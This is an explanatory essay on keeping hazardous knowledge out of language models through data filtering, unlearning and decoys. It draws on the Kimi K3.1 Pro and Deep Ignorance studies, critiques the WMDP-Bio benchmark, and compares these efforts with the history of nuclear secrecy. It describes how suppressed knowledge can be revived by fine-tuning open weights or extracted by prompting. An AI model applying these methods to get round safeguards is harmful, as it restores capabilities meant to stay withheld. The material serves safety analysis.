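# Can hiding or corrupting hazardous knowledge keep it out of trained AI models?

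## What it means to keep knowledge out of a model

Large language models learn technical subjects from the text their developers train them on. Some of that text contains hazardous knowledge, meaning technical information that would help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, so the same facts can help a vaccine laboratory or a company's network defenders as well as an attacker. Developers have tried to build models that lack the hazardous knowledge but keep the rest, and some now cite its absence as a reason to think a model is safe. Judging such a claim requires working out what must be true of the model for the claim to hold, and what evidence would show it.

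In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had cut the model's hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled setting, while a similar version without the removals scored 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%. The version without removals therefore improved on Kimi K3 by 57 points, and the removals reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. Most of the new hacking ability presumably came with general coding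 skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with more training on top, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking was there before the new round began. Removing the hacking data therefore did not make the model unable to hack. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing a model that extends the frontier of cyber capability, and 81% may be consistent with that. It never claimed that the model knew nothing about hacking.

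OpenAI states that it filtered the training data of its gpt-oss models for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify letting anyone download a model.

### Where the knowledge sits

Hollandaise sauce is a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. A cook makes it by slowly whisking melted butter into warm egg yolks and adding lemon juice, though the mixture can split.

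A model that can recite a recipe for hollandaise stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers set during training, and not as a written copy of the recipe. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text, and a training program adjusts the weights bit by bit so that the model better predicts the next token (the unit of text a language model reads, roughly a short word or part of a word). If enough of the text describes hollandaise, the finished model will produce the steps when asked. Saying that the model "knows" the recipe means only that it can do this.

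Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, and it takes far less computation than the original training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which took about 15,600 chip-hours per model. Their most intensive attempt to put withheld knowledge back by fine-tuning used 305 million tokens and ran for 17 hours on two chips. This came to 34 chip-hours, about 1/460 of the chip-hours used to train the model originally.

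Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a closed-weight model only through the developer's service, where the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and shut out a customer. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall the copies, so Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by an American developer of such models, treats release as irreversible. It also describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence, which is the hope behind every method in this field. Monitoring on the developer's servers protects nobody once the weights are on someone else's machine, but knowledge missing from the weights is also missing from every copy unless someone adds it.

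### Absent, suppressed, overwritten

Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot give a recipe for hollandaise. Hollandaise is the forget domain, the subject the model should not know, and everything else, including the rest of cooking, is the retain domain. With data filtering, the developer removes pages about hollandaise before pretraining. With unlearning, the developer trains the model on everything, then changes it so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the recipe. With decoy data, the developer adds deliberately false material, such as thousands of pages saying that hollandaise is made from egg whites and cold oil, so that the model learns a false recipe.

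Hazardous knowledge can be absent from a model, suppressed or overwritten, and the developer's method does not guarantee which. Knowledge is absent if the weights never held it or no longer do. It is suppressed if the weights hold it but the model does not normally produce it. It is overwritten if the model produces a false version in its place. If a filter misses a few hundred pages of training data, the model may still learn an incomplete recipe. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge but may only suppress it. Decoys may replace the true recipe, or the model may hold both and give one or the other depending on the question.

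The most obvious form of suppression is a model that declines to answer. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, which shares its title with the group's study, contrasts this with real ignorance: a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is little help to a bomber, even if it never refuses. Suppression can also be less visible. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model, and that a little more fine-tuning revives them.

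This gives a way to tell suppression from absence. A tester can fine-tune the model on text unrelated to sauces, such as encyclopedia articles, and then ask for hollandaise. If the model gives the recipe, it cannot have learned it from those articles, so the recipe must already have been in the weights. The return of removed or withheld knowledge after further training is called relearning. Fast relearning also suggests suppression, because a handful of example recipes should not be enough to teach a whole cuisine from nothing. A failure to relearn is weaker evidence of absence, since the tester may just have tried the wrong thing.

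A model may be able to infer knowledge that was kept out of it. One that has never met the word "hollandaise" may still have learned that egg yolk binds fat and water, how mayonnaise works, and at what temperature yolks set, which is nearly enough to derive the sauce. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard this as a basic constraint on unlearning, since a model may recombine the harmless knowledge it retains into the capability that a developer removed. Under their strict definition of forgetting, the changed model should neither exhibit nor retain what it was to forget, and should perform as before on everything else. In a dual-use subject these two requirements conflict, because making hollandaise hard to derive would mean also removing what the model has learned about mayonnaise, and perhaps about eggs.

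Someone who finds a gap in a model's knowledge knows to look elsewhere. If the knowledge has instead been overwritten with false information, they may waste time and materials on a confident wrong answer before suspecting it. This is why overwriting is attractive, but it also misleads people who ask for legitimate reasons.

### Whom the gap has to stop

A claim that a model lacks some knowledge means little until someone names the opponent. Three are worth keeping apart.

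A novice can only chat with the model and has no access to its weights. They may rephrase the question, break it into pieces or invent a reason for asking. Good suppression might be enough to stop them, although Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers extracted supposedly unlearned knowledge from models by prompting alone.

A skilled person who holds the weights can do much more, including fine-tuning the model, examining its internal workings and removing safety filters. With an open-weight model, anyone with the skills and some rented chips can do this, and computing power will rarely stop them. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training material is the likelier bottleneck. The fairly harmless research dataset they used belongs to a package of datasets and tests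 that cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. How much of it an attacker would need is not well understood. An attacker who already has hazardous material also gains less from a model trained on it.

A well-funded state has laboratories, experts and archives, and it can train its own model. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), the head of the American developer Anthropic, names authoritarian governments that build more powerful models as the primary concern, whether or not those models have open weights. The same reasoning applies to filtering, because a government that trains its own model can include data that a company leaves out.

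"Keeping knowledge out" can also mean prevention, delay or added difficulty. Prevention means that the opponent never gets the knowledge from the model. Delay means that the opponent gets it later, which helps if defences improve in the meantime. Added difficulty means that the opponent needs more money, data or expertise to get it, and that some opponents give up. Delay and difficulty often go together, but their effects depend on the opponent. A state can spend enough to overcome difficulties that would stop a lone attacker, but its plans could be ruined by a delay that a patient lone attacker may not mind.

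Researchers who work on open-weight models mostly aim for less than full prevention. EleutherAI says it is after "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness". It does not expect filtering to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes it will hold against people who have little data. Tamper resistance is how much further training or other alteration a safeguard survives, so a claim about it should give a number and describe the attack. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, which the researchers say is not very much in absolute terms.

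The same method can therefore have different effects on different users. Suppose a developer successfully filters hollandaise out of an open-weight model. A novice who asks for the recipe gets nothing useful, so the filtering has prevented the novice from learning it from this model. A trained chef can download the weights, fine-tune them on a few cookbooks and get the recipe within days, so the filtering adds only a short delay and the price of the cookbooks. It has no effect on the state kitchen, which never needed the model. Test results for the novice do not carry over to the chef, and a developer who reports only how its model answers questions has tested only the novice's case.

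### Measuring ignorance

Researchers cannot confirm that a piece of knowledge is missing by inspecting a model's weights, so they ask the model questions and count the correct answers. A thorough exam on weapons would itself be hazardous, so they usually use a proxy benchmark, a set of harmless questions on closely related topics. To test whether a model knows how to make hollandaise, for example, an examiner might ask about emulsions and the temperature at which egg yolk sets, then infer from the answers whether it knows the recipe.

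The standard proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology is WMDP-Bio, the biological part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Subject experts wrote its 1,273 questions, which cover dual-use biology and laboratory techniques. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25% on average.

Random guessing is a poor baseline for a multiple-choice test. It scores 25% on a four-option biology test, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Test writers tend to qualify the correct option and write the wrong ones with less care. For example, if a question asks why hollandaise splits and the choices are old lemons, a cheap pan, too much salt, or butter that went in faster than the yolks could absorb it, a person who has never cooked will get it right. Under the usual correction for guessing, a score $s$ on a four-option test implies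 real knowledge of a share $k = (s - 0.25)/0.75$ of the questions. That formula would credit the longest-answer rule with knowledge of 28% of the questions, even though the rule uses no biology.

The researchers then gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right option on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. The highest scorer's training data ended before the benchmark became public, so leaked answers do not explain the result.

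*Deep Ignorance* therefore introduces two stricter versions. One drops those 405 questions and keeps the remaining 868 as a more robust multiple-choice test. The other shows the model only the question, without the options. The model's choice is the answer, out of the four, to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation, adjusted for length so that short answers gain no advantage. This works for 1,076 questions; the other 197 make no sense without visible options, for instance because one option is "all of the above".

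Scores differ greatly between versions of the test. The study's own unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full test, 43.2% on the robust questions and 36.3% with the options hidden. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open-weight model from Meta, scored 72.4%, 64.6% and 46.3%. Some of the last drop reflects the harder format, since the model can no longer compare the answers. Even so, anyone judging a WMDP-Bio score needs to know which version produced it.

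A filtered model might also score low because the filter removed exam-style text along with the biology, leaving the model bad at exams. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points and the gap between them remained, so the filtered model probably scored low because it lacked the tested facts.

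A model that doesn't know the tested facts is not necessarily harmless. WMDP-Bio measures recall, but causing harm may also require planning, interpreting images, using software tools, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from one another. The material for the filter in *Deep Ignorance* also came from a collection that includes the papers behind the exam questions, so the test favours the filter, and a low score is weaker evidence about dangerous facts outside the collection. An attack that fails to extract knowledge sets only a lower bound on what a better attack could do. The test can also overstate the danger, because a model can do well on harmless questions and still be useless to an attacker.

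Moonshot's hacking test has the advantage of measuring the ability itself, because a model can be tested on software flaws in a sealed environment. Biology rarely permits such a direct test. A developer can instead give the model to a simulated attacker before real attackers get it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such an exercise from August 2025, in which staff fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks, and compared the result with other models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. This comparison at least addresses the risk from a skilled person who has the weights, but it measures the danger only relative to other models.

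## How long nuclear secrets held against other states

Developers have been trying to keep hazardous knowledge out of AI models for only a few years. Efforts to keep nuclear weapons knowledge from rival states began in 1939, and the dates when those states tested bombs anyway are public. Nuclear secrecy is a harsh test of withholding knowledge, because a state can hire physicists, mine uranium and keep working for years.

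### The missing papers

Early in 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms can split (fission). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in the United States, saw that if each split set off others, the chain reaction might be used in a bomb. In *The Intellectual Migration* he recalls writing on 2 February 1939 to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France. Szilard proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing on it if a chain reaction looked possible.

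That spring Szilard's group, which included Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller, enlisted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to seek a voluntary ban on publication. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, leading American and British physicists agreed but Joliot refused, apparently because an American journal had published a letter on the subject that was sent in before all the Americans had joined. Because of his refusal, publication continued freely for about another year. The historian Spencer Weart finds that the physicists' self-censorship did not become fairly complete until more than a year after this first attempt.

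By then Soviet physicists had a good deal of research to work from. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes papers that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton wrote between 1939 and 1941 on the conditions for a chain reaction. The two physicists relied heavily on an article by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, who later recalled wondering whether to publish it. Peierls used the same article to show the British government that a bomb was feasible.

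Late secrecy may still have helped. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite, a cheap material, would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result from their own measurement and dropped graphite. If the American figure would have corrected them, withholding it did real damage to the German project, but only because the German measurement was wrong.

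The censorship itself helped reveal the weapons work it was meant to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, came across some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he concluded Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project. Flerov had a personal reason to notice the silence, because he had co-discovered a new form of fission in 1940 and no American had responded. A bookseller's blog by Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, who worked for the Soviet project's scientific head, as calling this lack of response one of the things that convinced the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. TIME even told its wartime readers that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary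 censorship, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

Flerov was right, but his letter probably mattered less than the story suggests, because Moscow already had better evidence. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London had passed on a secret report in which a committee of British physicists judged that a bomb was possible. Stalin's government did not act on it at first because the German army was approaching Moscow and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, and Holloway links that order to intelligence about German work. The archivists' summary of a later letter to Beria from Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prompting the small programme that followed. An expert could infer from the missing papers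 that a secret existed and roughly what it concerned, but not how to build anything.

### Choosing what to publish

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 revealed that an atomic bomb could be made at all. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) calls this the biggest secret. Days later the American government published Smyth's history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The book sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. It had no copyright restrictions, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in Russian.

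Officials published the book after judging that each fact in it was already common knowledge among specialists, bound to come out soon, or inessential to another country's bomb project. They also wanted to set a limit on disclosure, so that anyone who had worked on the bomb would know what they could discuss and the public would not press for more. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* is the standard history of American nuclear secrecy, as saying that "disclosure could be a form of control as well."

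Smyth wrote mainly about physics, because officials regarded the engineering as more secret. Two reviewers in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of Wellerstein's book, point out that this unintentionally led readers to think some secret of the bomb lay hidden in atomic physics. The limit was also hard to enforce. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a book that a group of physicists sent to a publisher in early 1946. They said any physicist could have learned its contents from Smyth and recent journals, but they still ran into trouble.

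Congress put the limit into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Before the war, American officials had mostly classified particular pieces of information for a limited time, but the new category covered a whole subject permanently. Harris (2021) explains in *How nuclear information has been hidden* that the Act's wording could be read to mean that such information is "born secret", no matter who produces it or where. Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death.

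Like a data filter for an AI model, the Act restricted information by subject, and the officials who applied it had the same trouble with dual-use knowledge. They could not cleanly separate weapons technology from power station technology. In the 1950s the government wanted to promote nuclear power abroad, so it declassified many studies for two international conferences in Geneva, whose published proceedings ran to 49 volumes. Restricting information by subject was also hard to defend in court, and in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print an article on the hydrogen bomb.

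Some of the leaders involved with the bomb doubted that they should focus on guarding knowledge. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed it, preferred to control nuclear materials. President Truman said in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that November that the Americans should protect their practical production methods, which scientists could not hand over as formulas. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, tried to corner the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the supply. But *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) reports that Groves also leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while Congress was drafting the Act, and suggests that Restricted Data might never have existed without that leak.

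### The Soviet bomb

After the war, many American scientists warned that other countries might have a bomb in as little as five years. Many politicians thought that no other country could build one unless the secrets got out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and slightly sooner than even the scientists had warned.

Americans were shocked at how quickly the Soviet Union built the bomb, but it was two years behind the Soviets' own schedule. Holloway reports that Kurchatov had originally promised one for 1947, and that Beria had to write to Stalin to explain that the scientists would miss the date.

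Spies gave the Soviet Union a lot of information. Kurchatov learned from the British report that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, later sent information on the properties of plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. Soviet scientists had no samples to test. Fuchs also sent a fairly detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

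The Soviet copy of the American bomb still needed plutonium, and Fuchs seems to have known little about how to produce it. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would find enough uranium. A search party in Germany had located about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The large deposits were found in 1946, in the Soviet zone of Germany. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. The first plutonium production reactor had problems and stood idle for a year. Soviet glues, washers and solder differed from American ones, so engineers had to measure the properties of their own materials even where they had full American details.

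Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data as a goal and to check their own results, not as a blueprint. This was partly because of Soviet secrecy. Kurchatov kept stolen papers in his desk and could not tell most of his staff where his ideas came from, so they credited him with remarkable intuition.

Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet project. Holloway thinks the project could have gone ahead without intelligence, but more slowly. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, two of the reviewers in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, conclude from Wellerstein's book that espionage did not speed up the bomb by much, "if at all".

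As a rough check, the timetable suggests that the stolen design saved perhaps around two years, and possibly much less. The design saved time only if Soviet scientists would otherwise have finished their own after the plutonium was ready, and the plutonium was late. They could also have fallen back on a different type of bomb that used enriched uranium, some of which they had by 1951. The estimate excludes any effect the earlier reports had in persuading Stalin to start.

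The hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, is a better test of secrecy. The physicist Hans Bethe thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb, "this time we have a real secret to protect." Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out its key concept in 1951. Wellerstein remarks that the concept was brief enough for someone to give away on the back of a napkin. The United States tested a bomb based on it in November 1952.

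The Soviet Union tested a weaker weapon of its own design in August 1953 and an equivalent of the American one in November 1955. Holloway concludes that Soviet scientists reached the idea themselves, based on a letter they sent to their leaders shortly before the second test. If so, a short, valuable and apparently well-kept secret gave the United States a three-year lead. Even that lead may have been partly due to Soviet officials not knowing how powerful the 1952 test had been. They learned what such a bomb could do from an American test in the spring of 1954, less than two years before the Soviet Union tested its equivalent.

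Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These dates are poor measures of how long the secrets held, because they also depend on when each government decided to build a bomb and what it could afford. Britain had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, and China had Soviet help. Shapin judges that the Soviet Union and China could have managed the science and technology without spies.

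### The centrifuge

In 1946 the Netherlands and Norway asked the United States for classified nuclear information. By 1960 Europeans had nuclear knowledge of their own that worried the US government, and the historian Machiel Kleemans notes that the United States was then asking them to classify their own work.

Much of the concern was about the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for power stations or, with further enrichment, for bombs. Centrifuge plants are smaller, cheaper and easier to hide than the plants the Manhattan Project used. Marshall (1959), who was in charge of classification at the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge* that the design had to be secret in case an "unfriendly nation" got hold of it. Two months later, the commission's research director told other agencies that about 20 countries could build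 a centrifuge plant.

One attempt to withhold the machine had already failed. Burr (2015) describes in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* how Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from a West German firm in 1954. The Allied authorities, who still occupied West Germany, blocked the sale, but Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, after the occupation ended. By then, American officials were not very worried. The machines were slightly obsolete, and Marshall assured Congress that the Brazilians did not know how to make more.

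Meanwhile, know-how had spread as people moved between countries. The Soviet Union captured the physicist Gernot Zippe at the end of the war and put him to work on centrifuges. He returned to Germany in the 1950s and then joined an unclassified project at the University of Virginia, where American scientists learned from him what the Soviet team had achieved.

In July 1960 American officials toured Bonn, The Hague and London to propose that everyone classify new centrifuge work. They heard several objections:

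- German diplomats feared that secrecy would look like weapons research, which treaties forbade them.
- British experts said that the open literature might already be enough for an inefficient plant that could still make bomb material.
- Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, pointed out that the Germans had published widely, but thought that practical know-how was still unpublished and might be the key.

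John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but that it was "worth trying". He had earlier said that controls could work only "for a while". The aim was to control only new work, since nobody could withdraw what was already published.

The four governments reached an informal agreement in 1960 and 1961. While they were still negotiating, someone leaked the talks to a trade newsletter, and on 11 October 1960 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* put the story on their front pages. One headline called the centrifuge a cheaper way to make an atomic bomb. Any newspaper reader could now learn which technology the Americans feared, without the expert knowledge Flerov had needed in 1942 to see what the physicists were hiding.

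The agreement did limit how many people had access. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge secrets, compared with 20,000 for the older enrichment method. But an official task force conceded around January 1967 that a country might make significant progress using only unclassified information.

About 15 years after the agreement, a Pakistani metallurgist named A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from the Dutch, German and British programme. Burr stresses that to build a bomb for Pakistan, Khan's organisation also had to buy dual-use equipment through secret supplier networks. From the 1980s it sold designs and parts to other countries, including Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's programme stayed largely secret until 2002, according to the National Security Archive. Historians dispute whether Khan's help gave Iran much of a head start.

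Other countries managed with little or no such help. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge programmes in some 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic machine without foreign assistance. He counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). By his account, lack of access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp told MIT News that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. Many countries that could have built a bomb have not tried, so their restraint is weak evidence that secrecy works.

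### Whether secrecy was worth it

Wellerstein gave D'Agostino what he considers the most charitable case for nuclear secrecy: it may not stop a country from building a bomb, but if it adds some expense or time, diplomats can use that time. He thinks the argument is hard to prove but not crazy. The three-year lead on the hydrogen bomb is consistent with it, and so is the gap between the centrifuge agreement and Khan's theft. Test dates would also miss some of the effect, because they leave out any government that found a bomb too expensive and gave up.

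Most reviewers who draw on Wellerstein's history, however, tend to doubt that secrecy did much to stop other states. Lebovic and Mistry write that the real hurdles to a bomb have been material and political, and they quote his conclusion that the value of secrets "appears overblown". Shapin reports him calling nuclear secrecy "at best a form of 'security theatre'". In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein says it is not clear that secrecy does much more than slow things down a little. He told D'Agostino that having the written information has rarely determined whether states succeeded or failed at getting nuclear weapons, and that money, treaties, allies, enemies and sabotage explain more. In the book itself, he is less sure than his reviewers and writes "I still don't know" about whether nuclear secrecy works.

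Secrecy also hampered the country that imposed it. Groves wanted each scientist to know only what the job required, and Oppenheimer had to persuade him that they would build the bomb faster if senior scientists could talk across specialities. After the war, political vetting and the division of knowledge made it harder for the weapons laboratories to recruit and use the people they needed.

The sceptics have the stronger case when a state has good physicists, heavy industry and a firm decision to build a bomb. Withholding information delayed the Soviet Union by a few years at most, and much of its pace depended on mines and reactors. The Soviet case is weak evidence about weapons that need no mines or reactors. It is also weak evidence about small groups with no laboratory, because the historical record doesn't include the groups that secrecy might have stopped. Wellerstein points out that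 someone who learns how to process plutonium still needs the plutonium, a plant and the skill to survive the chemistry, whereas the code of a computer virus is already the finished weapon. Where information makes up more of the weapon, secrecy should protect more than it did in the nuclear case, but a single leak should also do more damage.

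## What outsiders rebuilt from public sources, and what they could not

The governments that built bombs in spite of American secrecy had laboratories, large budgets and sometimes spies, so their success doesn't show how much of a bomb a few people could work out from public material alone. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, set up an experiment to find out.

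### Three physicists and a library

Livermore's Nth Country Experiment was named after the officials' term for whichever country would get the bomb next. According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished doctorates in physics when they came to Livermore on short appointments. Robert Selden joined them in 1965. The three had studied radioactive decay, solids and liquid helium, and none had training in weapons physics. Their task was to design a "credible" bomb on paper, powerful enough that a handful of them would change a small country's foreign relations.

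The three physicists could read anything unclassified and ask laboratory staff for calculations and experiments that used only openly published methods. Requests and answers had to be in writing, because the physicists might otherwise have learned from a weapons designer's expression whether an idea was right. The staff answered only what they were asked, and didn't volunteer that the physicists were on the wrong track. The physicists found that working out the right questions to ask was a major part of the problem.

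Livermore had planned for the work to take one year, but it took almost three, some of it part-time. By December 1966, when the physicists submitted their final design, they had spent about three person-years, almost half of it on the final report and other documents. The design itself therefore took roughly one and a half person-years. They could have finished sooner with the easier of the two bomb types used in 1945, but according to the National Security Archive, they chose the harder one because it interested them more and had more room for development. Two laboratory reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

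In April 1967, Livermore staff evaluated the design by calculation, using computer programs that the physicists had never had access to. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told the physicists their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was unconvinced. He was working from a heavily censored summary, in which the reviewers' calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and the reviewers thought the physicists were too confident about the size of the explosion. He found no sign that anyone else expected the bomb to work as planned, and guessed that it would yield a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima. Records released since then partly settle the matter, showing that Frank told officials at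 later briefings that the experiment had succeeded and that a State Department notice from the time called the design workable. The government still withholds the calculated yield, so outsiders cannot tell how good the design was.

The physicists produced only a design and made no parts. Livermore left out engineering, fabrication, and the production of nuclear material, which Frank called the first major technical problem. The physicists' imaginary country was assumed to own the necessary plants. According to an appendix to the summary, the plants for making the material would cost about $60 million, plus some $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

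Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since Livermore hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime designers, they knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of publications on related science. But the rules also held them back, because a real country could have assigned more people and let them talk freely to its engineers.

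### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The experimenters thought their atomic bomb was credible without a test explosion, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Finding the idea behind the hydrogen bomb was easier than designing one. In 1976 Herbert York, a former head of Livermore, published a history that criticised the secrecy around the weapon. He mentioned that one central technical fact was still secret and declined to reveal it. Howard Morland, a journalist and anti-nuclear activist with little training in physics, decided to find out what it was.

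Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* describes how Morland spent two years combing public sources, talking to former laboratory staff and trying out ideas on physicists who had no access to secrets. He also read encyclopedia articles. Wilson notes that Edward Teller, who co-invented the idea Morland was looking for, wrote one of them. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, agreed to print the result.

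On 27 February 1979 one of the magazine's editors sent the article to the Department of Energy, which by then ran the weapons programme, and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

The case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin. The government argued that public facts can become secret once someone collects and combines them. It also argued that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, supported the second argument in a sworn statement.

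Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, barred publication of Morland's article. As far as he knew, no American court had stopped a publication in this way before. He thought the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists. He argued that experts can overlook simple ideas for a long time, citing a mistake by French physicists in the late 1930s that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first test. He also reasoned that mistakenly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, which, unlike an unjust restriction on the press, could not be undone.

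While the magazine appealed, the secret kept appearing elsewhere. Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, reports that Morland found the government had already declassified it by mistake. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then Charles Hansen, a private researcher, described his own version in a letter to another senator, which the *Madison Press Connection* published in September.

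The Justice Department moved to drop the case the next day. Its spokesman said this was because of the newspaper's publication, according to *H-bomb article restraints ended*, a news report from the time. Wellerstein thinks the government also thought it might lose, and by dropping the case it avoided a ruling on whether information that private citizens work out for themselves can be "born secret". The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress* puts the magazine's legal costs at $150,000.

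*The Progressive* printed the article that November. Morland recalled that reporters received his explanation of the secret with "polite uninterest". Warren had found that publication would speed up other countries' development of hydrogen bombs, but there is little sign that it did. By Wellerstein's count, no new country except possibly Israel developed one during the rest of the Cold War. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, 19 years after the article. This is only weak evidence that publication was harmless, because few countries could have used the information.

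### Censorship as confirmation

Before the lawsuit, Morland's account was an amateur's best guess. The magazine had asked whether the article was accurate, and the lawsuit more or less confirmed that it was. Wellerstein (2015), in *H-bomb headaches*, writes that the account then became the standard picture of how the weapon works, apparently because the government's interest had validated it.

A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose readers give a published claim an even chance of being right. Suppose too that officials try to suppress nine in ten true claims but only one in ten false ones. Once officials try to suppress this claim, readers should put the odds at nine to one that it is right. In general,

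$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{suppression} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{suppression} \mid \text{false})}$$

Officials avoid revealing information only if the fraction equals one. They would have to act against false claims as often as true ones, or not act against any.

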